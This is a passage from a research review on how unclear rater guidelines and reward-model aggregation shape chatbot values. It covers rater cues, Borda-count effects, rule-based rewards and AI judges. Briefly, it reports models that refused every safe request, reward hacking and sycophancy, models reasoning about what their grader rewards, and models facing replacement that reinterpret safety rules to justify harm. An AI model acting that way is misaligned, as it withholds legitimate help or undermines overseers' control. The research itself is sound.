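A case also counts as a consensus when one principle favours a reply and the other 20 are neutral, even if that one principle is "avoid professional advice" and barely matters to the question. The share of conflicts also depends on the list of principles. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles should reduce indifference but will probably increase conflict, while making principles more specific does the reverse. The 15 to 20% figure is therefore specific to these 21 principles, and raters using another guideline could face far more or far fewer conflicts.

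Indifference is harder to see in ordinary preference data, because a rater who must choose between two replies produces a label even with no reason for the choice. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to compare abstract values in pairs and also allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends". Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of the answers were one of these two, which a forced choice would have hidden. If human raters respond similarly, many of the 42 indifferent pairs in the invented set would enter the training data looking like real preferences.

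### Confidence, length and citations

A rater without a criterion still has to decide, and some features of a reply, such as a refusal to answer, are much easier to notice than a factual error, which takes work to find. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score replies from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group check the same replies for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

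Asking a narrower question did not remove the problem. The researchers mixed in replies that a model had written for a different prompt. Being irrelevant doesn't make a reply less accurate, but the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in these replies, as though their poor overall impression had influenced how they judged accuracy.

Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either confidently or hesitantly. They checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error and found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the confident replies. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. The correlation alone proves little, because good replies may simply sound more confident, but that wouldn't explain the missed errors.

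Those models are long out of date, but the weakness persists. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time, with differences between languages. The participants were acting as users, and a paid rater with time to check might be more careful.

Length is the best-documented cue. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 replies that 1,396 people had scored from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Before starting, participants had said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and safety, but nobody had asked them about length. Length still had the strongest association with their scores. Among replies to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.6 more points. Lists and headings went with 1.9 more points, and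 refusal language with 2.1 fewer. Words of caution made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100.

It would be unfair to call these participants inconsistent. Cautious wording had almost no connection with how safe they thought a reply was, so the researchers may have used the wrong measure of safety. Participants who cared more about a quality gave higher scores to models that other people considered strong on it. They also saw longer replies as more factual and informative, so they may have treated length as a sign of something they valued.

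Yang and colleagues tried to separate length from quality in their study of legal answers. In 300 pairs, they regenerated the weaker answer to reverse which answer was longer, then had lawyers judge the pairs again. About 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for better answers was associated with length. Yang and colleagues warn against treating all of this association as bias, since a thorough legal answer may need more words.

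The influence of a cue, such as citations, depends on who is judging. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of chatbots that search the web, users rewarded irrelevant citations (a coefficient of 0.27) almost as much as ones that supported the claim (0.29). But *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, reports a clear preference for relevant, correctly attributed citations. Its coefficient for length was also lower, at 0.14 compared with 0.33 in *Search Arena*. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found that human judges preferred fewer but more varied citations, and penalised replies whose citations didn't match the reference list. People who know a field and expect to check sources probably have less need to use the number of citations as a shortcut.

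Raters may also forget what the user asked for. In the mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues, raters re-read a reply in about half of the comparisons but rarely went back to the prompt. A rater who has forgotten that the user wanted two sentences may well prefer a six-paragraph reply.

### Personal and cultural norms

When the guideline leaves "harm" undefined, raters also decide for themselves who might be harmed. *Just a strange pic* (2025) asked people how harmful AI-generated images were to themselves and to others. Most saw less harm to themselves than to others, but the gap varied between groups, and among Black raters it was nearly a third the size of the gap among White raters. The study didn't establish whether the groups imagined different "others" or imagined the same people but made different assumptions about their sensitivity.

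Raters from different cultures also disagree about what is safe. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) grouped raters into four quadrants by cultural values and found a substantial number of items on which culture affected the verdict. Four language models struggled to predict each group's verdict, so a developer can't easily use a model to stand in for a missing group of raters. MLCommons tells raters to assume the user is in North America or Western Europe. This settles whose norms apply, but a rater in Nairobi has to guess what those norms are.

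### Guessing what the client wants

Companies do much labelling on behalf of clients, and what the client probably wants can matter more there than what the worker wants. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied two such companies in 2019, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. The workers labelled images rather than rating chatbots, but one project was close to a controlled experiment on what workers do when instructions leave something out. A potential client sent the Buenos Aires team video from a petrol station and asked them to count and classify the vehicles, without saying which categories to use.

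The team was free to choose the vehicle categories. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added others as they watched. They wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. A reviewer said they weren't used to such ambiguity. The quality analyst said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most."

Workers at this company normally took doubts to a reviewer, who could pass them up to a team leader, the quality department and finally the client. On an earlier project, the reviewer was sure of an interpretation until the client rejected it, and concluded, "I had been wrong all along." On Hart's view, if the instructions left the question open, the reviewer had not been wrong, because the client had just made a new rule. Workers at both companies nearly always accepted that the client knew best.

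The gap was harder to notice in Sofia, where a client wanted workers to label faces by sex, age and ethnicity, using a short list of categories that included "Caucasian", "Chinese" and "Latino". The researchers thought many faces would be hard to place, but the worker running the project said it was easy and that nobody had asked him about it. A developer that waits for raters to report gaps would have missed this one. Chatbot raters may have even less opportunity to ask, because they often work alone and for a firm they never deal with.

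### Borrowed and careless labels

Some raters let AI decide for them. Cox reported in September 2026 that employers had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do their work. One contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. Another, who shared what appeared to be a termination letter, described needing "a little boost" and finding no joy in the work. This is a different problem from an unclear guideline, but it affects hard cases similarly, because the chatbot's interpretation of "harmful" is recorded as if it were a person's.

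Labels that AI suggests openly can have a milder effect. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked these labels had a weak tendency to underreport errors, which saved them work. Those with a more negative attitude to AI corrected more labels and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more correct labels. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox they had chosen replies at random or deliberately picked the worst. Random choices alone are unlikely to account for the arbitrariness in Anthropic's data. A random choice opposes the consensus half the time, so even if all other labels followed the consensus, 58% of the labels would have to be random to produce an arbitrariness rate of 28.9%.

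### Improvisation that serves the guideline

Raters can't avoid improvising, but their improvising can either help the developer or defeat the purpose of the guideline. One way to tell which is to ask whether a rater's label would change if the guideline did. Suppose a tenant asks how to remove mould, and the guideline's only instructions are to be helpful and avoid harm. One rater chooses the longer reply because it warns against mixing bleach with other cleaners. Another chooses it because it looks thorough. If the developer then added "prefer the shortest reply that is safe to follow", the first rater would check whether a shorter reply also included the warning. The second would probably keep choosing replies that look thorough.

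A rater who follows the guideline and one who relies on a cue such as length can produce the same label, so the labels alone don't show which rule a rater used. Developers can check by including pairs in which the cue and the guideline favour different replies, much as Yang and colleagues did when they reversed the lengths. Developers could also give two groups opposite instructions about length. If both groups still favoured longer replies, the raters would be using length instead of the instruction.

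Evidence from Chen and colleagues suggests that people can adjust how much credit they give an answer for its length. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less credit. The study estimates that someone who asked for brevity in all their other conversations would give length roughly no credit, though the researchers detected such requests from only 7% of participants. These participants were following their own wishes, and it is unclear whether raters adjust as readily to someone else's.

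A personal norm is useful when the rater's role, in Coyne's terms, is to provide evidence of a community's views, but not when the rater is an extension of the developer. The petrol station team's guesses about its client's wishes suited a client who wanted its own categories applied, but a developer trying to learn what the public thinks would get guesses about its own views instead.

### Whether a longer list would help

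Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that adding more principles cannot remove the need for interpretation. Somebody must still decide which facts matter, how broadly to read a principle and how much weight it has against others, and each new principle needs interpreting too. The argument comes from hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, and especially from Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that people work out what a general text requires only by applying it to a particular case.

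The invented set of 100 pairs helps to test this. Suppose the developer adds two rules: "avoid harm" always beats "be helpful", and when no principle favours either reply, the shorter one wins. Every pair then has a definite label, including the 18 conflicts and the 42 cases of indifference, provided it is clear what each principle favours and no pair has two replies of equal length. A ranking and a default can therefore settle which principle prevails, a question Razeghi treats as part of the gap that a list can't close.

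Someone must still decide what each principle favours, for example whether a method for removing mould with bleach counts as harm. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, GPT-4o made these decisions, and the measures assumed that it made them perfectly. Razeghi is right that no definition of harm could remove this step, since somebody would have to apply the definition. But clearer rules can greatly reduce the judgement it requires. Comparing the lengths of two replies takes hardly any judgement, and in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, full criteria for hate speech made raters agree far more often than a one-sentence definition did.

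The two new provisions would also produce some terrible labels. For example, raters would have to prefer a vague reply about mould to a useful one whenever the useful one carried the slightest risk. Razeghi's argument is more convincing as the claim that a developer can remove most of the judgement about priorities, but only by accepting labels it would reject if it looked at the case. Many developers will sensibly prefer to keep the judgement.

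Razeghi's evidence about practice is weaker because it comes from Buyl and colleagues, whose raters were never shown the principles. Razeghi describes choices against a consensus as misreading or ignoring the text, but these raters had no text to misread or ignore. Razeghi also says that annotators "hold the real decision-making power" when principles conflict. The fieldwork by Miceli and colleagues suggests otherwise, since workers sent their doubts up to the client and accepted its answer. Chatbot developers also decide which raters to keep and which comparisons to discard, so raters may decide a hard case first but rarely make the final decision.

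Razeghi makes a further point about what raters can express at all. The best reply to the tenant might be to ask how large the patch of mould is. If neither reply on the screen asks this, no label can favour it. For the same reason, testing a model on fixed pairs of replies may fail to show how it handles a gap when it writes its own. Razeghi puts a limit on how far the two kinds of test can diverge:

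|R_own − R_fixed| ≤ 2 × L_max × TV

R_own is the model's average loss (a score for bad behaviour) on replies it writes itself, and R_fixed is the average loss on the fixed replies. L_max is the largest possible loss, and TV measures how different the two sets of replies are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The formula is correct but seldom informative. Two averages between 0 and L_max cannot differ by more than L_max, so the limit rules nothing out once TV reaches 0.5, and a model writing freely will rarely reproduce the replies in a fixed dataset. To learn how a model handles the mould question, its developer has to let the model answer it.

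## How differences in reading become model values

A reward model is trained on which reply each rater chose, but not on how the rater understood the guideline. When raters interpret the guideline differently, the model can therefore give the highest score to a reply that most of them ranked below another reply.

### What a reward model fits

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, the formula for paired comparisons that Buyl and colleagues fitted to conflicts between principles. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is still the basis of the most common training objective:

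P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the user's prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two replies to it, and y₁ ≻ y₂ means a rater prefers the first. The reward model gives a reply y the score r(x, y). The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns the first reply's lead in score into the probability that a rater prefers it. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%.

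Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula assumes that each reply has a single quality, which raters perceive with some noise, so it treats a 60–40 split as a sign that the two replies are close in quality. But the same split would arise if 60% of raters were certain of one reading of the guideline and 40% were certain of another. The formula has no variable for the rater or the reading, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

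### How the majority's favourite can lose

Raters instructed to "mark down replies that give medical advice" might compare three replies to a user whose father has crushing chest pain. Reply A declines to discuss medical matters. Reply B tells the user to call an ambulance. Reply C does too, and adds that the father should chew an aspirin while they wait.

Suppose 60% of raters read the instruction literally and rank the replies A, B, C, from least advice to most. The other 40% think the instruction's purpose is to get people to a doctor, so they rank the replies B, C, A. They put C second because it adds a treatment they think a doctor should decide on, and A last because it leaves the father without help.

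| Reply | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | −1.24 |

Raters prefer A to both B and C by 60 to 40, which makes A the Condorcet winner in voting theory. But B wins the most comparisons in total, because every rater prefers it to C. If all three pairs appear equally often in the data, the best-fitting scores also rank B first. The reward model predicts that raters will prefer B to A 58% of the time, although only 40% of them do.

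No three scores can reproduce all of these results. A's 60–40 wins over B and C imply that B and C are equally good, but the unanimous preference for B over C implies a huge gap between them. The scores that fit best place B above A.

With a share p of literal readers, A's total is 2p and B's is 2 − p, so A comes first only if p exceeds two-thirds. The developer can also change which reading prevails by changing how often it samples each pair of replies. If it had compared only A and B, A would have won with a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With all three pairs in the data, A comes first only if the developer collects more than twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair.

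Most people would be glad that B won this time, but the result doesn't depend on which reading is correct. If the 40% had misunderstood the instruction, their favourite would still have won.

### The Borda result and its assumptions

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a general version of this result. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. One of their examples is raters who interpret labelling instructions differently and so, in effect, label by different objectives. They show that preference learning with hidden context ranks replies by Borda count, the average probability that raters prefer a reply to the alternatives.

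The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it as a voting rule in the 18th century. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. The replies about chest pain would average 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4 points, the same totals as in the table. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the link between Bradley–Terry scores and Borda counts to the mathematician Zermelo, though the early proofs assumed that preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model.

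A reply with a higher Borda count must also have a higher score. When the fit is best, each reply's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. For B, the predictions are 0.58 against A and 0.82 against C, which add up to 1.40. If one reply had more actual wins than another but no higher score, its predicted wins would be no higher than the other's, so the predictions could not match the actual wins for both replies.

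The theorem assumes a finite set of replies, unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any reply. Real data are sparse, and real reward models have to generalise across prompts. A single contractor labelled most InstructGPT comparisons, so different readings would have mixed across similar prompts instead of within one. The Borda count therefore indicates what a reward model will tend to do, but it may be wrong about any given prompt. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that collecting several labels for each example could reveal where contractors disagree, and where one model is therefore unlikely to satisfy all of them.

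A Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information makes a response one point less useful to each of the 80% with high incomes and ten points more useful to each of the other 20%. This raises average usefulness by 1.2 points, but responses with the information lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

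There are two partial reassurances. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking will match average usefulness if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply. Differences in reading are unlikely to meet this condition, because literal and purposive raters will agree about a cake recipe and split over an ambulance. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) limits how bad the Borda winner can be when each rater's choices are noisy. The best reply is worth at most this many times as much to the average rater:

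(β/2 × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)))²

A larger β means that raters more reliably choose the reply they value more. The limit is 1.17 when β is 1 but about 25 when β is 10. Raters who apply a rule strictly probably have a β closer to 10, where the guarantee is weak.

Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, so a Borda winner that was very unlikely before training may stay uncommon. *Distortion of AI Alignment* notes that as developers relax this penalty, training moves all the probability to the Borda winner.

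### Detecting a split that nobody recorded

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model estimates a range of scores for each reply. In one version, it learns a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts that reply a will beat reply b with probability

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s warns the developer that something unrecorded is affecting how raters judge the reply.

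They tested this on Anthropic's 2022 data, without giving the reward model a label for whether a rater had judged helpfulness or harm. The replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two. The method had therefore detected that the data were mixed.

The researchers also tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for one trained on both. Raters were asked a different question for each dataset, which probably explains much of this gap, but the datasets also contained different conversations.

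To reduce the combined figure, the researchers judged each reply by a low estimate of its score, at the first percentile of its range. In the better version, this cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from using the low estimate, since without it the same version did worse than the ordinary model, at 32.1%.

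Such caution is a policy choice, because it lets the raters who read the guidelines most harshly almost veto a reply. For the chest-pain question, it would probably favour B, the only reply that nobody ranked last. But for the question about a safe daily limit of paracetamol, a small group of raters who mark down any reply that gives a dosage could push the model towards refusing.

A developer also can't always tell from the labels how its raters read the guidelines. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of at least three replies are necessary. If every pair splits 50–50, for example, the raters may form two groups with opposite rankings, or they may all be guessing.

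Attempts to recover a written rule from the labels have a similar problem. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes an experiment in which two language models each inferred a list of principles from the same preference data. The lists predicted new choices almost equally well, with accuracies of 65.7% and 66.0%, but their contents differed substantially. Asking raters how they interpret a rule while they work is safer than reconstructing their interpretation afterwards.

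### When OpenAI blamed the instructions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that unwanted behaviour "can arise" from "underspecified" instructions to labellers. The model could be too permissive, giving advice on committing crimes, or too cautious, refusing harmless requests. An early version refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later one suggested discount shops and duty-free, with warnings about smoking. OpenAI doesn't report a test that isolates the effect of the instructions.

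Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explained in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that without precise instructions, raters may fall back on personal biases, and the model can become overly cautious or judgemental. In one of their experiments at OpenAI, users asked about self-harm, and some raters favoured replies that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. An instruction to consider the user's location might have prevented this, but adding it later would have meant relabelling the old data or collecting more.

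An instruction about collecting replies caused a more serious fault. Raters had to write four varied replies to each prompt and score them from 1 to 7. The guideline didn't specify how often the replies to a safe request should include a needless refusal that was marked bad. Only a third of the safe requests had such a reply, so the data contained three times as many refusals marked good as refusals marked bad. The resulting model refused every safe request in the evaluation, even though the safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's data.

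The researchers then replaced one of the imperfect replies to each safe request with a refusal, and the next model no longer refused everything. This is unusually good evidence of causation, since the behaviour changed when they changed a specific part of the data. But the cause was an omission about which examples to collect, so the result doesn't show that raters had understood "safe" or "harmful" differently.

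### Replacing some labels with rules

Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards apply parts of the written policy during training, without first turning them into human comparisons. The policy divides requests into those the model should answer, those it should refuse briefly and those, such as requests about self-harm, that need a sympathetic refusal. The researchers split the policy into yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". An AI judge estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is then

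R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_helpful comes from a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness. Each φ is a feature, usually a single probability from the AI judge but sometimes a combination of several, and each w is a weight. The researchers fitted the weights to synthetic replies whose correct order followed from the policy, with a penalty whenever a better reply failed to outscore a worse one by at least one point.

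In an invented example, the helpfulness model gives a scolding refusal 2.0 points and a plain one 1.8. The statement "criticises the user's request" has a weight of −1.5, and the judge puts the probability that it is true at 90% for the scolding refusal and 5% for the plain one. The totals are 0.65 and about 1.73, so the plain refusal scores higher by enough to avoid the penalty.

The researchers needed only 518 replies labelled by hand, which they used to adjust the judge's prompts. They compared three large models:

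| Training data or reward | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules produced the best balance, though the human labels produced the safest model. In a smaller model, adding the rules to a reward model trained on human safety labels also cut needless refusals by about 16 percentage points. Members of the research team evaluated the replies for the table without knowing which model had written each one.

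These results don't show that a clearer guideline would have fixed the human labels. The human raters already had detailed instructions and months of practice on similar material. Mu and colleagues think that some of the policy's content gets lost when developers turn it into comparisons and then into a reward model, and that their method avoids this loss. The method suits features that are easy to check, and they concede that such rules would be harder to write for the quality of an essay.

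### Later cases

Developers and researchers have since described newer versions of the problem, often with an AI judge or an automated reward in place of human raters. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several of its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage this personality gave higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

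The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per reply as elsewhere. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in replies written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI suspects that a feedback loop made this worse, because developers reused the models' replies, including those that mentioned goblins, as training data. OpenAI retired the personality and removed the reward in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and also mentioned goblins often.

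Nobody had asked for goblins, but the reward in effect favored a reading of the standard "playful" that included them, and its designers hadn't noticed. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or an AI judge supplied the reward, so the case can't show how human raters understood the word. It does show that a reading rewarded in one setting can spread to others.

Explicit wording doesn't always prevent such drift. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used Claude's constitution to guide the preferences of a Gemma model, then fitted a reward model to its choices. The reward model favoured sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see this because the reward model gave each behaviour its own weight. They also tried a version in which undesirable behaviours couldn't have a positive weight.

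Gaps in a rubric can have similar effects. Scale Labs' *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that when the rubric left out important failures, training made replies more complete but less accurate and less concise. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Better checking of the listed criteria did not solve the problem because it did not add the missing ones.

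### Other causes of the same behaviour

A model's behaviour can also get worse even when the text describing how it should behave is sound. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) notes that the Model Spec explicitly discouraged this. The update included several changes, one of which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Giving raters a clearer definition of flattery would not have helped much if other rewards were outweighing their labels.

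The mix of prompts also matters. Without changing the rules, Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of requests the model should refuse to requests it should answer, and found a clear trade-off between safety and needless refusals. Training on helpfulness alone also made one of their models safer, even though that data contained no unsafe requests. They suggest that raters rewarded politeness, which may go along with safety. Someone who saw only the finished model might have wrongly attributed its safety to a safety guideline.

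Later training changes how often a model gives replies it learned in pretraining, so the same reward can produce different behaviour in models with different pretraining. Optimisation also affects what a model learns. OpenAI's alignment blog describes models that reason explicitly during training about what their grader will reward. Such a model might learn to satisfy the grader without adopting the values in the guideline.

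Raters' working conditions may also explain patterns in the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that these conditions may change what people notice or tolerate. If a whole team labels under the same tight deadline, its errors may be correlated, and a thousand labels may carry much less information than a thousand independent ones. A developer could mistake the effect of the deadline for a shared reading of the guideline. The paper presents this as a plausible, testable hypothesis and warns against attributing any behaviour to a single cause.

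### Experiments that change the text

Good evidence supports some of the links between a guideline's wording and a model's behaviour. In the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, full criteria changed human raters' labels, and a single sentence can change an AI judge's labels. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna labelled people's occupations from texts that didn't contain enough evidence, so the correct answer was "cannot determine". Promising payment for definite answers raised the rate of unsupported labels from 17.0% to 29.3%, and threatening to remove annotators with low accuracy raised it to 25.7%. The researchers did not train a model on these labels.

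The last link, from labels to the chatbot's own behaviour, is less certain, because the language models that Buyl and colleagues tested did not share their reward models' priorities. A few experiments, however, change the text and then train a language model. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that large models could learn to be harmless from a constitution with a single general principle, though more detailed constitutions still gave better control over specific harms.

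In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained one model on Anthropic's principles and another on principles that 1,002 Americans had helped to write. They matched the two texts in number of distinct ideas and did not modify the training algorithms. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed about as well on language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused. Because the two texts contained different principles, the experiment shows that content matters but does not isolate the effect of wording.

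In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) come closest to changing only the interpretation. They trained two copies of a model, each on documents about a different specification, and then trained both on the same conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One specification attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. Because the models had learned different reasons for the same preferences, they learned different values from the same conversations. The first preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

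They also compared a specification of five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the rules and one that added subrules. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour in tests where a model acting as a company's email agent learned that it might be replaced. Explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify harm. In one model, the rate of this fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

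This method may depend more on examples than it first appears to. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that the method's benefits for clauses left out of later training shrank when the researchers replaced demonstrations of those clauses in the documents with descriptions. In both studies, the model also learns from text about the specification itself. In ordinary RLHF, it would learn only from the effects of raters' choices, so neither study tests how a guideline's wording affects a model through those choices.

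A direct test would give randomly assigned groups of raters the same prompts and replies but different wordings of one instruction, then train a separate model on each group's labels. One group might see "mark down replies that give medical advice", and another the same sentence with its purpose added. Pay, deadlines and practice items would have to be the same for every group, and each label would need a record of the rater and the wording. A third group should receive the same wording as the first, to show how much two models can differ even when their raters read identical guidelines.

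An experiment on guideline wording could follow the training setup in *AIR* (2025), which studied how annotation methods affect a model. *AIR* started each time from the same 8-billion-parameter model and trained it on 30,000 pairs of replies with a simple method that needs no reinforcement learning. The experiment could then repeat the test with a reward model, where the Borda result applies most directly.

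Each wording would need several training runs, because results vary from run to run. The tests would also need many prompts on which the readings differ, such as the ones about chest pain and butter on burns. Even with 400 such prompts, two models that each gave the literal answer about half the time could easily differ by up to seven percentage points by chance. The models should write their own replies instead of choosing from pairs. The researchers could also train a model on a 60–40 mixture of labels from literal and purposive raters, to see whether it declines to help, as the majority wanted, or tells the user to call an ambulance.

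## Language models as readers of guidelines

Since 2022, developers have increasingly given guidelines directly to language models, which use them to judge replies or to decide how to answer.

### From constitutions to rubrics

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as using written principles twice. First, a model criticises and revises its own replies according to the principles, and the developer trains it on the results. The model then judges replies against the principles, and the developer uses these judgements as the signal for reinforcement learning. For example, the model may have to decide whether a blunt reply about a symptom is more harmful than a soothing one.

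Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in 2024, teaches a model to reason through a safety specification before it answers. Zhang and colleagues credit it with better results on adversarial tests and fewer needless refusals. The model interprets the rules each time it answers, whereas in RLHF interpretation ends when the raters finish labelling.

According to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), AI judges with written rubrics now score much of what models write, from summaries to medical conversations. Developers often combine judges from several companies and average their scores, which hides any difference in how the judges read the rubric. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* gives the example of OpenAI's test for political bias, in which a judge model looks for faults such as one-sided coverage. The rubric relies on terms like "legitimate viewpoints", which people from different political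 traditions would define differently.

### A text that is always in view

People forget long guidelines, as the American nursing-home inspectors did with their hundreds of rules. A developer can give an AI judge the whole text each time it rates an item, but the judge may still not use all of it.

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) tested how well language models follow codebooks, the term political scientists use for annotation guidelines. The three codebooks covered American protests, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos, and ran from about 600 to 3,900 words. Most of the models could match a definition copied from the Pakistani codebook to its label, so they could find the relevant passage. But every model changed some labels when the researchers listed the categories in a different order.

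In another test, the researchers added a note that a category did not apply if the document discussed an elephant, and inserted a sentence about elephants into the document. A model should reject the category only when both additions are present. Both models tested did poorly. One, Mistral-7B, also labelled a sentence about education funding as support for welfare, despite the codebook's rule that "This category excludes education."

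More detailed guidelines helped models classify political events in a later study. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) scored four models by F1, a measure of classification performance on which 1 is perfect. The average rose from 0.457 with category names alone to 0.574 with short definitions, and to 0.633 with examples and rules for easily confused categories. Reversing the order of the most detailed version still changed 21.2% of the labels. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed these changes, because they corrected about as many labels as they made wrong and accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 62.5%.

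Both studies used small models, with at most 12 billion parameters, so their error rates may not apply to the models that leading developers use as judges.

An AI judge can also repeat one reading across many labels. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 decided whether 600 short claims were fake news, in twelve batches of up to 50. One definition required facts about the news outlet, which the claims didn't contain. Under that definition, Sonnet labelled every claim in four batches "indeterminate" and every claim in the other eight "exclude". When the researchers reran one of the four "indeterminate" batches with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed to "exclude". They therefore treat the 600 labels as only twelve independent decisions. Human raters would probably have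 disagreed on individual claims, which would have warned the developer that the definition didn't fit the material.

### Whether AI judges follow the written definition

A language model learns the usual meanings of words like "protest" and "toxic" before it is given a guideline, so it can label most items correctly without using the guideline's definitions. To find out which meaning a model uses, researchers have to create cases where the usual meaning and the guideline's definition lead to different labels.

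A guideline's definition of a category can conflict with the everyday meaning of the category's name. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records American protests, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while another scheme, CAMEO, excludes them. A model that relies on the everyday idea of a protest would label events the same way for both projects. Halterman and Keith tested models with each definition attached to the wrong category name, and also with neutral names such as "LABEL_1". The models did worse in both cases, which suggests that they had been relying partly on the names.

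Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, measured how often a model followed the definition after such a swap. On protest reports, Mistral-7B chose the label that the new definition required 10.8% of the time and kept the original label 55.8% of the time. Random guessing among the eight categories would have followed the new definition 12.5% of the time. The researchers then trained Mistral and a Llama model on human labels from each of three datasets. Both models became more likely to keep the original label on every dataset, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Only one of the six model-dataset pairs became reliably better at following the new definitions, by 2 points.

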